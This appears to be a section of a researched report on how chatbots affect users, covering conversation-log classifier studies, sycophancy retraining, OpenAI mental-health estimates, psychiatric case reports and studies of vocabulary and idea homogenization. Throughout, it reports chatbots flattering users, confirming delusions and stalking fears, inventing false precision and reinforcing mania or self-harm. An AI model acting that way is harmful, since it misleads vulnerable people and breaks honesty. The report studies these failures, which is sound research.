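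The figure could also be too low, because some voters ask a chatbot about the election itself. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about an election roughly every 20 weeks. Users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of conversations. But if an undecided voter asks, a slanted answer could make up the whole reply, and they could read it the day before they vote, leaving little time for its effect to fade.

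## Conversation logs and clinical reports: how often harm shows in real use

In the experiments described so far, researchers recruited the participants and usually chose what they discussed. Conversation logs record what people ask a chatbot outside a study, including matters too serious or rare for a trial. Clinicians see far fewer people, mostly those who have become ill, but they can find out what happened after the conversation.

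### How a company studies private conversations

Staff can read only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. For larger studies, companies use language models as classifiers to sort conversations by written criteria.

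Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the most detailed account of how this works. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their method had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained, or 7%.
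2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.
3. The larger model also wrote short descriptions of what Claude and the user had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone. The researchers read these summaries instead of the conversations.

To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model matched that person's ratings 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first step discarded about 12% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

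These checks provide little evidence about false alarms, which matter a great deal when the problem is rare. Suppose 700 in every million conversations are severe and the classifier finds them all, but it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would then raise about 500 false alarms per million conversations, and about two in five of the conversations it flagged would not be severe. Checking 50 conversations is too few to detect an error rate that low, especially as the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. Discarding most conversations at the first step probably reduces false alarms, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure by how much.

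### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Someone deciding whether to leave a job might come away with a false idea of their prospects, adopt Claude's priorities in place of their own, or send a resignation letter that doesn't reflect what they want. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

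| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

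The scale for beliefs mostly measures what Claude does, so changing its default persona should affect scores on that scale most directly. Scores on the other two scales depend heavily on how much the user delegates. A franker persona might change them less, because some people would still ask Claude to make their life decisions.

Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations but had a rate below 1%, so the overall average is much lower than the rate for conversations about people's personal lives.

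Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation. Unjustified precision was the second most common way, and outright fabrication was rare. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emojis and the timing of text messages as proof of love, sometimes with a percentage. In another, it answered suspicions of organised stalking with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users' stories grew more elaborate. Most conversations of this kind escalated, as in the models of delusional spirals.

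Conversations that could distort users' value judgements or actions were usually steadier. People came back to ask whether they were in the wrong, or what to text next. Claude wrote some users' romantic messages word for word and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users mostly asked for this help and rarely objected, so Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but would not solve the whole problem.

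The summaries also show some of the classifier's mistakes. One scale was meant to find people who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged people who made Claude call them "Master". A harder problem is that the classifier, like Claude, has only the user's account. If Claude says confidently that a user's husband is abusive, the classifier could count the statement as a possible distortion even when it is true. Claude may still have been wrong to sound certain, but the log can't show whether the user ended up with a false belief.

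### From rates to daily counts

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. A similar estimate for ChatGPT needs three assumptions:

- **Messages.** Users send 2.5 billion messages a day. This figure dates from mid-2025, and ChatGPT has gained many users since.
- **Length.** The average conversation contains ten of those messages, which makes 250 million conversations a day. This is a guess. An average of 25 messages would give 100 million.
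- **Rates.** ChatGPT's conversations show severe potential as often as Claude's did in December 2025.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases per day, 100 million conversations | Severe cases per day, 250 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 76,000 | 190,000 |
| Value judgements | 48,000 | 119,000 |
| Actions | 17,000 | 42,000 |

The rows can't be added up, because one conversation can belong to several. They also count conversations, not people, so one person in a crisis might account for many of them.

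The assumption about rates is the least reliable. ChatGPT has a different persona, and people probably use it less for programming and more for everyday advice. If personal topics make up a larger share of its conversations, its overall rate could be higher than Claude's even if both gave identical answers.

Logs are useful for detecting changes because the samples are large. Suppose a new persona raised the severe rate for beliefs from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 1,200. On a service with 250 million conversations a day, that would mean about 16,000 more cases daily. In two samples of 1.5 million conversations, one from before the change and one from after, researchers would expect about 1,150 and 1,250 cases. That difference is roughly twice its standard error, so they would have about an even chance of detecting it. A trial with a few thousand participants would be far less likely to detect it.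 But the comparison between logs would work only if users and their topics stayed the same.

### Higher ratings and a rise during 2025

Claude's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

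This is a reason not to use such ratings as a reward signal without something to offset them, as OpenAI's April 2025 update also showed. It doesn't prove that users prefer the risky answers, though, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply.

Users who appeared to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it rated their conversations below average. This is almost true by definition, because the classifier identified those cases partly by expressions of regret. It is more informative that users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, so a developer can't rely on them to complain.

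The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Preference models predict which answers people will prefer and can serve as a reward signal in training. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit problematic answers, then had the model choose among them. Its choices neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers, so training with a model like this might not create the problem but wouldn't remove it.

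The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, so a change in persona is one possible explanation. But the increase was gradual, over several months, and Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models.

A shift toward personal topics can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started to give ratings. Better models could also have raised the share by making fewer mistakes. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about basic errors and five with disempowerment potential. If the complaints fall to 25 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment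 potential rises from 5% to 6.7%.

### Retraining Claude to give franker advice

Anthropic's study of personal guidance measured sycophancy, a milder and more common problem. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the 37,657 guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because people ask about them more often than about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

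Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Anthropic suggests that Claude is less able to stay neutral under pressure because its training emphasises helpfulness and empathy and it has only the user's account. Pushback may not be the whole cause, since people may argue more when a situation is ambiguous or painful.

Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview. Staff identified typical ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then built synthetic conversations about relationships around these patterns. The model in training wrote two answers to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded both.

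To test the result, Anthropic gave the new models real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and asked them to continue as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

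The new training data may have caused the improvement, but Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and does not claim to know how much the data contributed. The improvement on other topics could mean that the model generalised from the relationship data, or that some unrelated change made it franker about everything. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship data and one without, would distinguish between these explanations.

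Claude models graded the answers in both training and the study, so Opus 4.7 may partly have learned to give answers that Claude graders rate highly. Ratings by people who hadn't helped design the training would be a useful check. Neither kind of grading would show whether users made better decisions about their relationships.

### Signs of mental illness among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has published estimates for three more serious problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users who show possible signs of each one. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time:

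| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

If the percentages were still the same with 1.2 billion weekly users, the three groups would contain 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million people, with some people in more than one group. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these, and it doesn't appear to have published newer estimates.

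OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. More importantly, these figures count people who show signs of illness while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. Any service with 800 million users would have many who were already unwell.

A default persona can still affect how the chatbot treats those people. OpenAI had recently updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs and to encourage relationships with other people. The company estimates that the share of answers that fell short of its standards dropped by 65% both in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies and in those about suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance.

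Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measured the change from an earlier version of GPT-5 in everyday use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Even so, the results suggest that a developer can, within a few months, change how a chatbot responds to vulnerable people. But OpenAI measured the answers, not whether the people who received them got better.

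### What happens after the conversation

A conversation log usually ends before the user makes the decision they discussed. If a woman asks whether to leave her partner and the chatbot says yes, the log doesn't show whether she left. It also can't show whether she would have left without the chatbot's advice, or whether leaving was the right choice.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the few conversations in which users reported what they had done afterward. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting someone or ending a relationship. In a second group, about 1 in 5,600 conversations, users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached and then regretted it, as did one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

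The researchers consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. They are probably right that some cases are missing, but the classifier could also have flagged some conversations that it shouldn't have, and the team had only a handful of confirmed examples to check it against. Even a user who blames the chatbot can't know what they would have done without it.

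Looking at one conversation at a time also misses slow changes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. Each conversation might look only mildly worrying. Anthropic's safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and the company suggests studying each user across conversations instead, which would reveal more but require monitoring people more closely.

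### Case reports of delusions linked to chatbots

Psychiatrists have described several patients whose delusions (false beliefs held despite strong evidence against them) developed or grew during heavy chatbot use. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes one of the clearest cases, that of a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he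 contacted several politicians. He gradually recovered after hospital treatment, and seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Other cases have more possible causes. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic for the first time. She worked in medicine and understood how the technology functioned. But she had depression and anxiety, took stimulants for ADHD, and had a family history of mental health problems, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause.

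Sometimes the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After he started treatment, he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, and his symptoms improved little. The chatbot couldn't have started his delusion, but might have made it harder to treat.

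Chat logs from people who believe a chatbot harmed them give more detail about what was said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collected logs from 19 such people and reviewed every transcript by hand. Journalists had independently confirmed some of the events. A related test, *DelusionEval* (2026), had current chatbots continue conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed the same kinds of behaviour.

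These logs can show how a chatbot answered someone whose beliefs were becoming stranger, but not how often this happens, since the participants volunteered because something had gone wrong. The researchers would also need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. If those users received just as much validation, it would be harder to blame the validation for the delusions.

### Cause, amplifier or coincidence

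The best evidence on how often clinicians see psychosis linked to chatbot use comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found such a link in 28 patients, or 0.013%. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of those cases and was the subject of the delusion in 21%, but it rarely set off new symptoms.

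Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot. People have long had delusions about whatever technology is new, so a delusion that involves ChatGPT isn't by itself evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

Of the 28 cases linked to chatbot use, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the period after the release made up about 57% of the study. About 16 cases would be expected in that period even if chatbot use had stayed constant, and chatbot use grew enormously. Clinicians may also have become more likely to ask patients about it.

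Psychiatrists disagree about how much of the illness to attribute to chatbots. Østergaard argues that his patient's case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions in someone with no history of mental illness. But mania often first appears in a person's twenties, and someone becoming manic may sleep less, have grand ideas and want to discuss them at all hours. Heavy use of ChatGPT could therefore be an early symptom as well as a cause. The man's recovery doesn't settle the question, because people who have never used a chatbot also recover from manic episodes.

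The view that chatbots mostly worsen an illness already under way has more support. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about their experiences. A sycophantic chatbot can supply those answers at once and agree with the patient's explanation. This would fit the finding that 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those whose delusions merely involved AI. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Østergaard's group has also found Danish patients whose chatbots reinforced delusions, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders.

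John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, is more sceptical of the alarm. According to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he expected to see many such patients after reading the news, but they never came. His experience is compatible with Vanderbilt's rate of 0.013%, at which a clinician who had seen 1,000 patients would most likely never have met a case. The whole medical centre recorded about one case every six weeks. But medical records probably miss some cases, because patients don't always mention a chatbot and clinicians don't always ask.

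The Vanderbilt rate is compatible with OpenAI's much larger numbers because OpenAI counted anyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose records linked their psychosis to a chatbot.

Research is still thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found only seven articles on the topic, six of them conceptual. According to *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis, and the evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with chatbot features such as sycophancy. If so, the same default persona could be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few, and the developer wouldn't know in advance who those few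 were.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use, and whether they worsened when the chatbot agreed with a delusion. It wouldn't show how ill the patients would have become with a more candid chatbot.

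A developer could help answer that question by introducing a less sycophantic persona in some regions before others, and researchers could then compare psychiatric admissions between them. They would need records from many hospitals. Vanderbilt averaged only about eight cases a year, so even if the new persona prevented half of them, the drop at one hospital could be hard to distinguish from chance.

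## Text and speech data: whether people start to write and talk like the model

Large collections of text and speech can show whether a chatbot's habits spread through a population, including among people who never use it. But when a word becomes more common after ChatGPT's release, a model may have written the sentences that contain it, or people may have picked up the word themselves. Only the second would show that the chatbot has changed how people express themselves.

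### Why written text can't settle the question

Most of the early evidence came from scientific papers, where words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became popular. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises two large analyses. One implies that language models processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The other, of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, estimates that models modified 22% of the text in computer science and 9% in mathematics.

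These figures measure how much researchers use ChatGPT. A biologist who asks it to polish an abstract may publish the word "delve" without ever saying it.

Researchers disagree about how many words have been affected, even in writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found significant changes in 13% of the vocabulary that papers shared before and after ChatGPT's release, but some of those words rose or fell because researchers had moved on to new topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) estimates that slightly over a thousand words were affected, out of tens of millions of distinct words in its data. Plain words such as "good" and "happen" became less common, and the words that models favour rose and fell in use as developers released new versions. Most of this research covers English, although *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34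 Languages* (2026) has begun to look for similar changes in news writing in other languages.

A model's overuse of certain words seems to come from post-training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that neither the training data nor the models' design explains the overuse, which fits better with training on human ratings of answers. Vocabulary is therefore partly a by-product of how a developer shapes the persona, as ChatGPT's references to goblins were.

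### What people say in unscripted conversation

Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people have adopted a chatbot's vocabulary, because they can't paste its words into a live conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in podcasts. The newest version of the paper covers English-language episodes from January 2017 to April 2026.

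The researchers started with 1.4 million episodes and kept those with at least two speakers who took turns. Software trained on human judgements then removed episodes that sounded scripted, using clues such as hesitations and self-corrections. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk. They transcribed everything with the same software because YouTube's transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" in 2020, probably caused by a change in YouTube's transcription system.

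Researchers identified the words ChatGPT uses unusually often by asking OpenAI's models to polish texts written before ChatGPT's release and comparing the results with the originals. "Delve" ranked first. The researchers then had to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed.

The researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison words. For each word of interest, they chose 100 others whose use had followed a similar path over the previous six years. They excluded words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses, as well as close synonyms, since someone who says "delve" more often may say "explore" less. They then fitted the weights so that the mix matched the word's earlier path as closely as possible.

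In an invented example, "delve" appears in 2% of episodes before the release, and two comparison words appear in 1% and 3.5%. Weighting the comparison words 0.6 and 0.4 also gives 2%. If they later rise to 1.1% and 3.6%, the same weights predict 2.1% for "delve". If "delve" actually appears in 3% of episodes, it is about 43% above that prediction.

The real result for science and technology podcasts was similar. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% above its control, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. When the researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 comparison words in turn, none departed from its own control as sharply. But the rise didn't last:

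| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above control | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7% below its control during the earlier period, so the 44% figure doesn't describe English speakers in general. The word may have spread first among people who read a lot of AI-written text.

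Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, although plain words had become rarer in scientific writing. This may be because a model editing a paper replaces "good" with a fancier word, while a speaker who learns a new word keeps using the old one too.

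Yakura and colleagues also tested in an experiment whether a chatbot can directly change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used the same word from a pair of ordinary synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". The players then did puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

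Random assignment makes this good evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot without meaning to. It is weaker evidence of lasting change, since the test came minutes later and involved a similar task. People also copy one another's words in conversation to a comparable degree, so the chatbot is unusual mainly because so many people talk to the same one.

### Why "delve" fell back

Yakura and colleagues suggest two causes. Newer models used the word less, and the public learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing.

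Successive GPT models added "delve" less often when they polished research abstracts. GPT-3.5 raised the odds that an abstract contained the word about 380-fold and GPT-4o raised them 40-fold, while GPT-5 used it slightly less than the human authors had.

However, the timing suggests that public awareness of ChatGPT's fondness for "delve" also mattered. Use of the word in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, when GPT-4o still overused it heavily and a year before GPT-5 came out. If people had merely stopped hearing it from a chatbot, they would probably have gone back to using it as often as before. Podcasters ended up using it less than that, which could happen if they were avoiding it. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's signature words, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common in speech than they used to be. They seem less notorious than "delve", so speakers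 have less reason to avoid them.

The figures for the sample from all categories are harder to explain. Use of "delve" had barely risen there, yet it ended up 35% below its control (95% interval 7% to 57% below). Many people may have started to avoid a word they had never used much, but the control may also have become less accurate over time.

Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing two groups of words, the ones that models have dropped but nobody mocks and the ones that people mock but models still use. If awareness is the main cause, people can resist a chatbot's influence on their language once they notice it, but they are unlikely to notice a habit as small as saying "mug" instead of "cup".

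### Whether the words were already on the rise

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words associated with AI became roughly 23% more common on average, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant change. The researchers are cautious about attributing the increase to ChatGPT.

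Fourteen of the individual words became more common and six became less common, including "realm", another supposed sign of AI writing. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but the result was not statistically significant because the word appeared only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards. Even after the rise, it occurred only about once in 230,000 words.

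Anderson and colleagues matched the number of episodes from each podcast, but episodes of Lex Fridman's show became much longer, so its share of all the words grew from about a fifth to nearly a third. The rise of "align", one of the few significant increases, may simply reflect more talk about aligning AI with human values.

Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Words and phrases also spread without AI, as "awesome" and "touch base" did. ChatGPT may have learned these words from people and then amplified their spread.

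Yakura and colleagues' method deals with part of this objection, because each synthetic control matches the word's trend before ChatGPT's release. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable acceleration in the words ChatGPT uses unusually often. An unrelated fashion could produce the same result only if it sped up at about the time of the release. But the podcasts don't show whether speakers picked up the words from ChatGPT itself, from papers it had edited, or from colleagues.

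Anderson and colleagues say that to settle the matter, researchers would need to follow the same speakers for years and record their AI use, exposure to AI-generated text and word choice. Even then, people who use AI heavily may differ in other ways from those who don't. A stronger test would randomly assign users to chatbots that tend to use different synonyms and record the users' ordinary conversations months later.

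### How people phrase their requests

Chat logs let researchers follow the same people over time, but only while they are typing to a chatbot. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users between April 2023 and May 2024. It separates what each user asked for from the phrasing around it. For example, in "Can you please write a Python program?", "write a Python program" is the task and "can you please" is the phrasing.

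Users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five conversations the average regular user had settled on two to four ways of asking. Early habits tended to persist. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Some of this gap reflects lasting differences in politeness, but early use still predicted later use after Zhu and colleagues adjusted for each user's general tendencies.

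The habits weakened when users changed models. The researchers found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed from their last requests to GPT-3.5 much more than those last requests had differed from one another. The users may have been testing how the new model responded, but they may also have saved different kinds of task for the stronger model. The two models differed in ability as well as manner, so the result can't be attributed to the persona.

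As people used the same chatbot, each person's phrasing became more uniform, but different people's phrasing did not become more alike. The average distance between different people's phrasing stayed at about 0.156 on a scale where 0 means identical, while consecutive requests from the same person were 0.08 to 0.11 apart. The study didn't test whether anyone's phrasing came to resemble the chatbot's.

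### How similar different models' answers are

A chatbot can also make people's work more alike by giving them the same ideas, and other companies' chatbots may offer the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. To measure how similar the answers were, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

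When the same model answered a question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the questions. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most models called time a river when asked for a metaphor about it. Two models from different companies both used the words "bold, eye-catching" to describe a set of phone cases.

Any two sensible answers to the same question will have something in common, so these scores should be compared with those of other answers to the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such answers typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang, Chai and colleagues' pairs did so two to three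 times as often, so they were still unusually similar, but much less so than the original comparison with unrelated questions had implied. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages with answers that volunteers had written to the same prompts.

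| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Using different models recovered about half of the variety lost by asking one model instead of different people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but shortening them barely changed the gap in variety between one model and a group of people. The study had only about three human answers per prompt and did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

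Embeddings also miss much of what people notice about a chatbot's manner. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, layout and how answers open and close. The models expressed similar content in different words, and their openings and closings were among the features that differed most. Two chatbots with distinct personas could therefore give much the same advice, and a user who consulted both might think they had received a second opinion because the manner was different.

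Between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more repetitive on most of the measures that changed significantly. But the models grew further apart from one another on 14 of 21 such measures, even as the overall meaning of their answers converged. This helps explain why earlier embedding-based research found that models' creative answers were becoming more alike.

### What happens to people's writing and ideas

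In most experiments on people, AI improves individual work but makes the results more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI were somewhat more creative than those who worked alone (g = 0.27, an effect size much like d), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). Only a minority of the studies measured diversity, so the diversity estimate rests on less evidence.

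*Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, a 2026 review, describes the same trade-off in fiction. It reports an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but resembled one another more. It also cites three studies of essays, in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as an essay by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote its essays without human help, so this result shows what could happen if people let a model write for them, not how they write with some help from one.

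Variety can fall sharply when everyone has the same narrow task. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study in which people invented toys. Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas produced without it. The same review reports that 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis improved but converged on similar openings. A chess engine has virtually no persona, so good advice from a shared source can reduce variety regardless of how it is delivered.

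AI can also make one group's writing more like another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, their essays on subjects such as food lost references to rituals and other local details. The suggestions saved the Americans more time than the Indians, probably because they were closer to what the Americans wanted to write.

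Two reviews from the University of Southern California argue that such effects could reach beyond style. *The Homogenizing Effect* warns that a few widely used models could reduce variety in language, perspective and reasoning. The second review, described in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, argues that models favour the outlook of people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. Even when users write in other languages, the models often answer with American or European examples.

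The reviews make a plausible case, but much of their evidence concerns the models' output or a single writing session. *The Homogenizing Effect* itself notes a lack of studies that follow people over time. If Indian participants went back to their usual style as soon as the suggestions disappeared, the tool would have had no lasting effect on how they write.

There is also evidence that AI can increase variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw examples of AI's ideas before coming up with their own were no more creative individually, but their ideas were more diverse as a group. They still had to think for themselves after seeing a few examples, whereas someone who writes with a chatbot can accept its first suggestion. The stage at which people consult AI may therefore matter as much as how varied its answers are.

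The wording of a prompt can also affect how often models express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were good. Developers could put similar instructions in a system prompt so that users wouldn't have to write them.

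### Whether shared words mean shared beliefs

Neither the word counts nor the experiment in the podcast study is evidence that people have come to agree with ChatGPT or with one another. The study measured how often people said certain words, most of which express no opinion. Two people can both "delve" into immigration policy and reach opposite conclusions. The experiment used synonyms because they mean the same thing.

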